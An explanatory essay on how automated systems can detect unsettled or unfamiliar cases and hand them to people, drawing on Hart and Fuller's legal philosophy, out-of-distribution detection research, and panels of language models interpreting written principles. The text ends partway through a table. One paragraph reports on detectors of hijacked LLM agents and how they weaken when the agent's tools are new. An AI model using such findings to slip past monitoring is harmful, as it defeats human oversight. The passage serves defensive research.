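# Deferring novel cases to human judgment through abstention and escalation

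## What makes a case fall outside a specification?

Abstention and escalation let an automated system avoid deciding a case that its instructions do not settle. A bank's fraud filter and a language model that books travel both work from a specification, meaning the rules, objectives or constraints that state in advance what the system should do. Most cases they meet are settled, because the specification and past decisions under it clearly give one answer. In an unsettled case, the specification gives no answer, several answers, or one that the people who wrote it would probably reject. A designer can let the system guess in such a case, or build it to detect the difficulty and hand the case to a person. Handing over a case takes time and attention, so it is important to know which cases are unsettled and why.

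Philosophers of law worked on that question long before engineers did, and their standard example is a park.

### Hart's rule and its doubtful cases

In a 1957 lecture at Harvard, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking vehicles into a public park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it is much less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. According to Dajović in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, Hart argued that people could not use a general word to communicate a rule unless the word had standard instances that nobody doubts, "a core of settled meaning". Around this core is a "penumbra" of debatable cases that share some features with the standard instances but lack others. Hart was answering the legal realists, who stressed how little rules determine what courts do. According to Schauer (2008) in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles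 in the Park*, Hart thought the realists had spent so long on difficult appeals that they underestimated how often rules apply without difficulty.

Hart later gave two reasons why doubtful cases keep appearing. Rule-makers do not know what situations will arise, and so they have not worked out what they want in them. The council that bans vehicles has cars and buses in mind and has decided that quiet matters more than the convenience of drivers. It has never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so no earlier decision covers that case.

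Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". He took the term from Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of language who had introduced it in 1945 for stranger cases. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote Waismann's examples of a cat that grows to a gigantic size and a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation. Past use of "cat" or "gold" does not settle what to call these things. Waismann held that more accurate rules can remove vagueness, as when people agree to count a man as tall from 1.835 metres upwards, but cannot remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance where doubts will arise. The distinction is not sharp, and Shapiro (2025) concedes that the usual definition of open texture does not seem to exclude the borderline cases of an ordinary vague word.

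Open texture, in the broad sense that covers both Hart's and Waismann's examples, is the property of general terms that leaves their application to some unforeseen cases undecided. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, distinguishes the two men's examples by the kind of surprise involved. Hart's legislators were thinking about cars but could easily have thought of skateboards if prompted, whereas Waismann meant experiences that nobody can yet imagine. Bix connects the two by imagining a draftsman who spends hours listing every object that might count as a vehicle and writes a clause for each. Any case the draftsman still misses begins to resemble Waismann's cat. For someone writing a specification, this connection probably matters more than the difference, because extra clauses reduce the number of unsettled cases but never eliminate them.

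Bix also denies that Hart proved, from the nature of language, that someone must exercise judgment in doubtful cases. On Bix's reading, Hart accepted that officials could fix a rule's meaning and apply it mechanically, but objected to the consequences, because such a rule cannot adapt. Leaving room for judgment is then a policy choice with benefits and drawbacks, and the designer of a machine faces the same choice.

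### Fuller's truck

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller mostly criticised Hart's account of the core of clear cases, not the penumbra. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked what Hart would do if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck, "in perfect working order", on a pedestal in the park, and neighbours who thought it an eyesore invoked the no-vehicles rule. Fuller argued that easy cases are easy only because every purpose the rule might have would lead to the same result. A noisy car has to stay out whether the council wanted quiet or the safety of people strolling, so nobody notices that they have consulted the rule's purpose.

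He added a second example, a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. One defendant had fallen asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. Another had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. Read literally, the rule applies only to the first man, though the legislature presumably meant it for people like the second.

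Schauer thinks Fuller found good examples but explained them badly. If meaning depended wholly on purpose, the truck would not be a vehicle, and there would be no more to argue about than if the patriots had planted a bed of poppies. The example works because the truck is a vehicle and banning it would be silly. Schauer grants that the truck is a slightly flawed example, since someone could say that a truck bolted to a base is no longer a vehicle, but the dozing passenger is clearly asleep. Hart's distinction between core and penumbra therefore blurs the difference between cases where the language is unclear and cases where the language is perfectly clear but the law gives a bad result.

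When clear legal language produces a bad result, courts have sometimes departed from it and sometimes enforced it. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the New York statute on wills, read literally, let a man inherit from the grandfather he had killed, but the court refused to let him have the inheritance. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the Supreme Court enforced a filing deadline of "prior to December 31", despite the argument that Congress obviously meant to include the 31st. Schauer declines to name a winner between Hart and Fuller, and he seems right to, since there are cases like the memorial truck and also cases where a driver with a family and a picnic reads the sign and turns around. His more useful point is that departing from the words of a rule is a power that a legal system can grant to its officials or withhold, and withholding it means accepting some bad results.

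### Five kinds of trouble at a park gate

Suppose the council now installs an automated gate at the entrance. It has a camera, a program that classifies what the camera records, a barrier that stays down until the program raises it, and a line to a warden. Its specification has three rules: refuse vehicles, admit people on foot, and admit anyone who shows a disability pass.

| Arrival | Kind of trouble | Has the program met its like before? | Does the specification settle it? |
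|---|---|---|---|
| A family car wrapped in mirrored film | Unfamiliar input | No | Yes: refuse |
| A bicycle | Vague term | Yes, hundreds a day | No: "vehicle" may or may not cover it |
| A pass holder driving an ordinary car | Conflicting rules | Yes | No: one rule refuses, another admits |
| An army truck on its way to a memorial plinth | Clear rule, absurd result | Yes | In words only: the authors would probably reject the answer |
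| A riderless horse | Missing instruction | Perhaps not | No: no rule deals with animals |

The mirrored car is an unfamiliar input, meaning one unlike the data used to train or test the system. The program may well fail to identify it, but the rule clearly covers it, and anyone standing at the gate would recognise a car and refuse it. The program identifies the bicycle with near certainty every time, but the rule leaves open whether a bicycle is a vehicle. A statistical alarm for unusual images would therefore flag the car and miss the bicycle, even though only the bicycle is unsettled under the rule. In practice a case is often both unfamiliar and unsettled, as the horse could easily be, because people who write rules and people who collect training data both work from what has turned up before.

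Vagueness like the bicycle's also arises in real court cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* (2002) describes *Garner v Burr* (1951), in which an English farmer had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it down the road behind his tractor. A statute made it an offence to use a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres on a road. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not count a chicken coop as a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision, reasoning that Parliament wanted to protect road surfaces and that iron wheels damage them. Both courts knew what the English word means, and more information about the coop would not have helped. On the encyclopedia's account, they disagreed about how far to pursue Parliament's purpose when doing so meant convicting a man under a word that did not clearly fit.

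Conflict and absurdity are sometimes hard to tell apart. An American statute of 1825 punished anyone who wilfully obstructed the mail, and in *United States v. Kirby* (1868) the Supreme Court held that it did not apply to an officer who had arrested a mail carrier. Punishing the officer could be seen as an absurd result of one clear rule, or as a conflict between that rule and his duty to make arrests. At the gate, the difference affects how the rules can be fixed. A rule of priority ("a disability pass overrides the ban on vehicles") permanently resolves the conflict, but nobody can list in advance all the arrivals for which the ban would be absurd.

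The council could also fill every gap in its rules by adding a closing rule that admits whatever no other rule refuses. The horse would then be admitted, but this would only move it from one row of the table to another, from a missing instruction to a clear rule whose result the council would probably reject.

A formal proof that the gate meets its specification also does little for the four unsettled arrivals. Such a proof takes the specification as given and shows that every possible run of the program complies with it. Without a closing rule, the gate complies whether it admits or refuses the horse. Where the rule itself is wrong, the proof guarantees the wrong result. An ambulance coming for a collapsed jogger is a vehicle, so a verified gate will always keep it out. Conflicting rules are a partial exception, because no program can obey both, and attempting the proof may expose the contradiction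 before anyone arrives. For the bicycle, the proof has to use some formal stand-in for "vehicle", such as a list of types, and it cannot show that the list matches what the council meant. Shapiro and Roberts observe that when people define technical terms, they make them precise enough for the purposes at hand, and open texture may remain.

### Abstaining, asking and escalating

A system that recognises an unsettled case can avoid deciding it alone. It can abstain, which means declining to answer or act. It can ask for a missing fact, preference or interpretation and then continue the task. It can also escalate, which means passing the decision itself to a person with authority over it. Here, "handing over" means either asking or escalating, and the "reviewer" is the person who receives the question or decision.

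How neutral an abstention is depends on the machine's default position. If the gate abstains when the army truck arrives, it leaves the barrier alone and displays a notice that it cannot deal with this arrival. The barrier was already down, so the driver is in effect refused entry. If the barrier normally stood open, the same abstention would let the truck in.

The gate might send the warden a question, such as whether the council has approved a memorial delivery today, and then apply its rules to the reply. This works when the specification has a rule that uses the reply. If the warden says that the mirrored object is a car, or that bicycles do not count as vehicles, the gate can apply its rules. But none of its three rules mentions approved deliveries, so a "yes" about the truck does not settle what the gate should do.

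If the gate escalates, it sends the picture and the known facts to the warden, who decides whether the truck goes in. The gate then raises the barrier or keeps it down as the warden instructs.

Courts mostly cannot abstain or escalate, though they could be allowed to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* reports Hart's concession that, where existing law does not regulate a point, a legal system might require its judges "to disclaim jurisdiction", which is a form of abstaining, or to refer the point to the legislature, which is escalation. Hart thought judges in fact make a limited amount of new law in such cases, but he treated that as an optional feature of a legal system.

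### Better judgment and the right to choose

There are two easily confused reasons to involve the warden. The warden may judge better than the program, or may have the authority to make a choice that the rules left open.

An order can require judgment in applying a standard, or it can leave the choice open. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) illustrates the difference with two military orders taken from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. If a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant must use judgment, but the lieutenant has already set the standard, so someone with better service records could choose better. If the lieutenant instead tells the sergeant to pick any five men, better records would give no such advantage. Even a clerk who knew everything about the platoon would not be the person the lieutenant told to pick. Shiner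 explains the difference with Schauer's point that rules distribute power, with looser wording leaving more of the decision to whoever applies the rule.

Hart and Dworkin disagreed for decades about whether an unsettled case has a right answer. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tim wants to get out of it, and the community is split over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilege. Very few of the legislators had thought about the question, but Dworkin maintains that it may well still have a right answer. Historians cannot agree whether Richard III murdered the princes, but this does not mean there is no fact of the matter. Lawyers likewise talk as if a contract must be either valid or not, however hard it is to tell which. Dworkin allows that some legal questions have no right answer,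 but expects them to be rare in a mature legal system.

Hart, by contrast, rejects the idea of "one uniquely correct answer" for cases in the penumbra and speaks of a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests (quoted by the Oxford Law Blogs). Where the rule does not dictate the decision, he says, the person who applies it "must take the responsibility" for deciding what it means (quoted in Sebok 1999, *Finding Wittgenstein at the Core of the Rule of Recognition*). Dajović shows that Hart also distinguished discretion from mere taste. Discretion calls for a choice that the chooser can defend with reasons, so a guest who prefers a martini to a sherry is not exercising it.

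The dispute affects why the program should call the warden. If Dworkin is right about bicycles, the council calls in the warden for accuracy, and the case for calling would weaken if the program became more accurate than the warden. If Hart is right, there is no right answer for the program to find. Even if it reasoned better than every warden in the country, it would still have no standing to decide whose interests in the park give way. Hart's picture seems to fit most specifications better. Dworkin was confident about a mature legal system, which has many statutes and decisions from which to argue towards an answer. Three rules on a gate provide very little from which to work out the right answer about a horse.

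Even on Dworkin's view, someone must have the authority to decide, because people who agree that a right answer exists can disagree about what it is, and the barrier has to be either up or down.

Rule-makers sometimes specify who should decide the cases their rules leave open. Hart distinguished express discretion, where the rule-maker openly delegates the choice, from tacit discretion, where the rules fail to single out one result and nobody has assigned the choice to anyone. "Admit horses if the warden agrees" would grant express discretion. The gate's actual rules don't mention horses, so the discretion is tacit, and the warden's right to decide is open to question. Bix notes that Hart passes over this problem. Hart writes that "we" frame the rule and "we" settle the unforeseen case, as though one body did both, but in most legal systems different bodies do. With an automated gate the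 separation is complete, because the council wrote the rules and the machine that applies them belongs to no rule-making body.

A reviewer can therefore have good judgment and still lack the authority to act on it. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court enforced the plain words of the Endangered Species Act to protect the habitat of a three-inch fish, though the majority conceded that this sacrificed great public benefit and millions of dollars. Congress then amended the Act the same year. The warden who looks at the army truck may likewise see that the ban makes no sense here but have no authority to waive it. In that case the gate has escalated to the wrong person, and the decision belongs to the council.

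## How can a system detect an unfamiliar input?

When a car wrapped in mirrored film drives up to the park gate, the gate's program can compare the car's picture with its training pictures. Methods for making this comparison are called out-of-distribution detection. The name comes from treating the training data as draws from one probability distribution and an unfamiliar input as a draw from another.

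Nearly all methods follow the same steps. The designer chooses a formula that turns any input into a single number, the score. The designer then runs the formula on a batch of familiar inputs and sets a threshold that most of them, usually 95%, stay within. In use, the system flags any input whose score falls beyond the threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) explains how to set the threshold when the score measures distance from the training data. The designer sorts the distances of n familiar inputs from smallest to largest and takes the one in position n(1 − α), where α is the tolerated false-alarm rate. For 2,000 pictures and a 5% rate, the threshold is the 1,900th distance.

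The designer can set the threshold without examples of unfamiliar inputs, which helps because nobody knows in advance what those inputs will be. But a threshold set this way controls only the share of familiar inputs that the system flags by mistake. It doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the system will catch.

### Confidence, distance and density

The simplest score is a classifier's own confidence. For each class i, a neural network computes a raw number $f_i(x)$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these:

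$$\max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Low confidence from a classifier suggests an unfamiliar input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. When a real digit was paired with a noise image, however, the digit had the higher confidence about 90% of the time. The confidence therefore can't be treated as the probability of being right, but it can still be used to rank inputs by how familiar they are likely to be.

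Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 9, 1 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 4, −4 and −5. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall size of the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

This "energy" is about −9 for the first set of logits and −4 for the second. Training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so a high energy suggests that an input is unfamiliar. In one of their examples, a familiar picture and an unfamiliar one had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

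Distance scores use the network's internal representation of the input, usually the list of numbers z that the network computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis score, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied to neural networks, takes the average representation $\mu_c$ of each class and measures how far z lies from the nearest one:

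$$\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ records how much the training data vary in each direction, so a given distance counts for more in a direction where familiar inputs hardly vary. The formula fits best when each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on real representations and found that the classes did not have this shape. Their alternative, which assumes no shape, scales every representation to length one and measures the distance from z to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set, $\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$. With k at 50, one stray training picture cannot make an unfamiliar input look familiar.

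A system can also estimate the probability density p(x) of the training data directly and flag inputs where it is low, but this fails when the model assigns higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers, averaging 2.39 bits per dimension on them and 3.46 on new CIFAR-10 pictures, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture. A model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 pictures as more likely.

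Their analysis traces much of the effect to the averages and variances of the two collections. House-number pictures vary less than object pictures and are near the middle of their range, where the density is high. An input can have high density and still be strange, as a biased coin shows. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Sequences with about 600 heads are each far less likely, but there are vastly more of them.

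An obvious fix is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tested this on batches of pictures and reported a case where it fails. With a model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR pictures scored as more typical than new faces.

A better model would not remove the difficulty, because density depends on how the data is represented, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. For example, if the sides of a cubic box are equally likely to have any length from 1 to 10 centimetres, every box has the same density when measured by length. But when the boxes are measured by volume, the density at the smallest box is 100 times the density at the largest, so the large boxes look suspicious.

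Density also doesn't measure how likely an input is to have come from another source. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a curve of the same shape centred on 2. The values −2 and 2 have equal density under the familiar curve. But if both sources are equally common, 2 is about seven times more likely to be unfamiliar than familiar, while −2 is about 400 times more likely to be familiar.

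### Measuring a detector, and the base-rate problem

Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Much of the literature, including work by Liu and colleagues, instead reports FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass. The two figures can differ a good deal for the same detector.

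Sun and colleagues compared the scores on one network trained on CIFAR-10, using five collections of unfamiliar pictures. The table shows the share of unfamiliar pictures that were wrongly accepted as familiar when 95% of familiar ones were accepted.

| Score | House numbers | Photographs of places | Average of five collections | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 60% | 62% | 58% | 0.909 |
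| Energy | 54% | 43% | 38% | 0.931 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9% | 84% | 38% | 0.865 |
| Nearest neighbour | 28% | 48% | 29% | 0.946 |

Mahalanobis distance is the best of the four scores on house numbers and the worst on places, so a designer who tests on only one collection could easily pick the wrong score. Training also affects the results. The nearest-neighbour average fell from 29% to 11% when Sun and colleagues trained the network to give pictures of the same class similar representations.

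AUROC does not account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so a detector that scores above 0.9 can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are novel, and a detector catches 95% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 95 novel cases and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Fewer than 2% of its flags are correct, and a reviewer has to open about 54 flagged cases to find each novel one. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand. If 10,000 of the cases were novel, about two-thirds of the same detector's flags would be correct.

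Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about this in 2016 and reported a second measure that takes base rates into account. A designer who knows how harmful each kind of error is can set the threshold accordingly, but when unfamiliar inputs are rare, false alarms can still outnumber correct detections.

### What a detector can learn without strange examples

In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any algorithm could be guaranteed to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best detector available to it as the training data grow. The rate of improvement must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

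Detection is not learnable across all possible combinations of familiar and unfamiliar sources, except in trivial cases where the algorithm has no real choice between flagging and accepting. This is because the sources can overlap. When the same input could come from either source, the best decision depends on how common each source is, and familiar data contain no information about that.

Fang and colleagues also proved, in a second impossibility theorem, that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap. The theorem assumes that for every input, at least one available detector would flag it; that the detectors have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension); and that there is no upper limit on how many inputs they may accept as familiar. For standard fully connected networks, detection on non-overlapping data is learnable only if the number of possible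 inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, but this offers little practical reassurance because even a small colour picture has 256 to the power 3,072 possible versions.

The same work has positive results, for instance when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and a single detector can come close to the best possible performance on both kinds of error. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to AUROC and concluded that one algorithm should not be expected to work everywhere.

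Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a more hopeful result that depends on an added assumption. They show that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not always enough to make detection learnable, even if the detector may take any form and the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. But if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from all familiar ones, a detector can use what is essentially the nearest-neighbour rule and accept any input within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags fewer and fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. Guarantees for systems that can question a mentor rest on different assumptions.

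Whether such a gap exists depends on how the network represents its inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell planes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented the dogs much like the cats.

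Confidence scores have a different fault. They reflect a classifier's uncertainty about which of its known labels to assign, so they can be low even for an ordinary picture. Many pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, contain several objects and so have more than one correct label. Confidence scores separated these familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Many unfamiliar pictures also got confident labels. Across 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

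The usual fixes had limited success. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection on most of the test collections, but lowered accuracy by more than ten points on noisy or altered versions of familiar pictures. Adding an "anything else" class worked when the new inputs resembled the examples in that class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

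Li and colleagues call the approach misspecified, with no easy fix. That seems right when a representation has lost the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, since no score computed from it can recover that difference. Larger models lose less, but the largest one Li and colleagues tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% error from overlapping features on a difficult ImageNet test. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because benchmark data have convenient properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. An engineer can't assume that the inputs to a deployed system will have those properties.

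### Language models, agents and robots

For language models, a common stand-in for unfamiliarity is perplexity. It is the exponential of the average surprise per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested perplexity as a stand-in for familiarity on OLMo, a model with public training data, and found that perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences occurred in those data. Perplexity therefore measures something like familiarity, but it has the same weaknesses as other density scores.

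Confidence scores can be very bad at detecting unfamiliar text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which scored 96% on data like its training data. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted more than 95% of the pairs from one unfamiliar collection and 92% from another. The low detection rate on the first collection is less alarming than it looks, because that collection poses the same task with the same three possible answers, and BART could well have answered many of its pairs correctly.

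Newer methods adapt the older scores to generated text. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses information from individual tokens and reports improvements in summarisation and translation. Its example of an unfamiliar input is a cooking recipe sent to a model that summarises news. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat each next-token choice as a classification, which lets them use out-of-distribution scores to find wrong answers in reasoning tasks.

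For agents, which act through software tools, a detector's performance depends on what is new. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors meant to recognize when an attacker has taken over an agent. In the original test, 99.3% of the runs used simulated worlds that also appeared in training, which might have inflated the results. But when the researchers held those worlds out of training, none of 25 comparisons showed a clear drop in AUROC. New tools hurt performance far more. The researchers hid a growing share of the 103 tool names that appeared in training, and once about half the tools were new, detectors trained on data from the same source had lost their advantage.

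Robots allow a more direct test because people can see whether the robot did the job. *OGAM* (2026) tested four models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. All four carried out ten standard instructions. When the researchers reworded the instructions but changed nothing else, success rates fell to 48–92%. A monitor that tracked where each model directed its attention caught 87–100% of the failures and wrongly stopped 3–5% of the successful runs.

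Base rates explain why these figures look much better than those in the earlier example. The weakest model failed 67 of 130 runs, and 58 of the monitor's 61 stops were correct. A stronger model failed 15 times, and 13 of 18 stops were correct. If that model failed once in a thousand runs, and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one stop in fifty would be correct.

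A system can also succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot closing a box succeeded 91% of the time in familiar conditions and 41% in unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions would therefore have stopped the 41% of unfamiliar runs that succeeded and missed the 9% of familiar runs that failed. The researchers instead monitored for failure, using one monitor that checks whether the robot's successive plans agree and another that uses a vision-language model to assess a video. Together, the monitors caught every failure, with 13% false alarms. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) likewise pairs a Mahalanobis score with a second detector because the two catch different failures.

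### Monitors of operating conditions

Engineers can also list the conditions in which a system may operate and have a monitor check them directly. For an automated vehicle, this list is called the operational design domain. It might allow driving on divided motorways in daylight, at up to 100 kilometres an hour, without snow or thick fog. During the drive, the monitor checks the vehicle's map position, its speed, the time and the weather sensor readings against the list. If any of them is outside the limits, the monitor triggers a handover to a person or a fallback, which is what the vehicle does when no one takes over.

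Such a monitor has practical advantages over a learned score. Each alarm comes with a reason, such as "fog", and engineers can test the limits one at a time. The monitor can also detect a limit in advance, since the map shows where the motorway ends.

A list of permitted operating conditions misses whatever nobody thought to include. A mattress that falls off a lorry on a dry motorway at noon breaks no limit. The list may also permit low sun and wet roads separately, without anyone having considered the glare they produce together. Sensors add further errors. For example, a rain sensor on the windscreen does not measure spray from the lorry ahead. The list's general words also have open texture, meaning that their application to unforeseen cases can be unclear. If roadworks send traffic along the opposite carriageway between two rows of cones, the list may not settle whether that is still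 a divided motorway.

The reworded instructions for the robots show the same gap. The room, the objects and the starting position had not changed, so a monitor that checked only those would have approved every run. But for agents, a short list of things to check could be quite useful. A program can easily count how many of an agent's tools were absent when engineers trained its hijack detector, and warn the engineers well before those tools make up half of the total.

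### The detector at the park gate

Suppose the council fits its gate with a nearest-neighbour detector and sets the threshold so that it flags 5% of ordinary arrivals. The detector should flag the mirrored car, but it may miss it. If the car's film mostly reflects trees and gravel, its representation could be close to those of pictures of an empty path, just as the dogs' representations were close to the cats'.

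If 300 cyclists come each day and look no more unusual than other visitors, the detector flags about 15 of them. These will have unusual bicycles or arrive in poor light, but the rule is no less clear for them than for the other 285. The pass holder's car looks like any other car. The army truck probably resembles lorries in the training data, so the gate refuses it without a flag. A monitor of operating conditions does no better, because it might flag every visitor on a foggy morning but miss the cyclists, the car and the truck at noon.

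The program probably flags the horse at first. But if a riding school opens nearby and the council retrains the program on pictures that include horses, it will stop flagging them, even though the rules still don't cover animals.

One of the faults that Li and colleagues found could be useful here. Confidence scores fall for familiar pictures that have several acceptable labels, and a bicycle at this gate is much like such a picture if the labels are "admit" and "refuse". A classifier trained on the past decisions of wardens who disagreed about bicycles might well give them low confidence scores. If a single employee had labelled every bicycle "admit", the scores would be high, even though the council had still not decided whether bicycles are vehicles.

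## How can a system notice that its rules do not settle a case?

A detector of unfamiliar inputs usually misses the bicycle at the park gate, because the difficulty lies in the meaning of "vehicle". To find that difficulty, a program has to examine the rule, for example by applying several reasonable readings of it to the same facts. The rule probably settles the case if every reading leads to the same verdict, but probably doesn't if the verdicts differ, because the outcome then depends on which reading someone picks.

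### Measuring disagreement

Suppose the gate's program consults ten interpreters. They could be ten language models, or one model under ten different instructions about how to read rules. Each receives the same description of an arrival and answers "refuse" or "admit". If p(y) is the share of interpreters who give verdict y, the entropy of the verdicts is

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

With two possible verdicts, entropy ranges from 0 bits when the panel is unanimous to 1 bit when it splits evenly. Here are three possible votes.

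| Arrival | Refuse | Admit | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family car | 10 | 0 | −(1 × log₂ 1) | 0 |
| Pass holder driving a car | 8 | 2 | −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) | 0.72 |
| Bicycle | 5 | 5 | −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) | 1 |

Entropy rises steeply at first, so a single dissenter in ten already produces a value of 0.47. This value is not the probability that a case is unsettled, so the designer still has to choose a threshold above which the program hands the case over.

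The riderless horse needs separate treatment because none of the gate's rules mentions animals. An interpreter who can only answer "refuse" or "admit" has to make up a verdict. The designer can allow a third verdict, "no rule applies". But if all ten votes are for that verdict, their entropy is zero, so the program must use the verdict, not the entropy, as the reason to hand the case to a human.

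### A panel of language models

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of disagreement. They took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude and rephrased each as a rule about a single reply. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether replies complied in real conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million chatbot logs. The first round tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations, and the main experiments used 5,000.

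For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most about a rule that required a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things. They disagreed about it in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81. A 4–1 split has an entropy of 0.72 and a 3–2 split 0.97, so the five models must often have divided three to two. This is probably because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. A reply that fixes a spreadsheet doesn't recognise any such right, so a judge could fail it for that or pass it because the rule seems irrelevant. He and colleagues note that the usual methods for training models on written principles never explicitly check whether a principle applies.

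They regard disagreement as a defect, because developers use verdicts like these to train models, and they tried two ways of reducing it.

One was to prescribe an interpretive strategy. He and colleagues adapted twelve strategies from the principles that American judges use to read statutes. "Narrow" keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words, "Broad" follows the rule's purpose, and "Omitted Case" treats anything the text does not cover as outside the rule. All five models used the same strategy to judge the 5,000 conversations again, on the five rules they had disagreed about most. The best strategy for each rule cut average entropy by between a quarter and a third, from 0.81 to 0.55 for the equality rule. But no strategy was best for every rule, and a few increased entropy. "Omitted Case" raised it from 0.64 to 0.67 on a rule about preferring human control.

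The other intervention was to rewrite the rules. He and colleagues used a single model as the panel, had it read each rule under the twelve strategies in turn, and worked on the five rules that caused the most disagreement. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version, it produced ten candidates per round and the researchers kept the one that caused the least disagreement. In another, they trained the smaller model with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original text. The table gives the best rewrites that kept the original meaning, with average entropy on the 5,000 conversations.

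| Original: a reply must… | Rewritten: a reply must… | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
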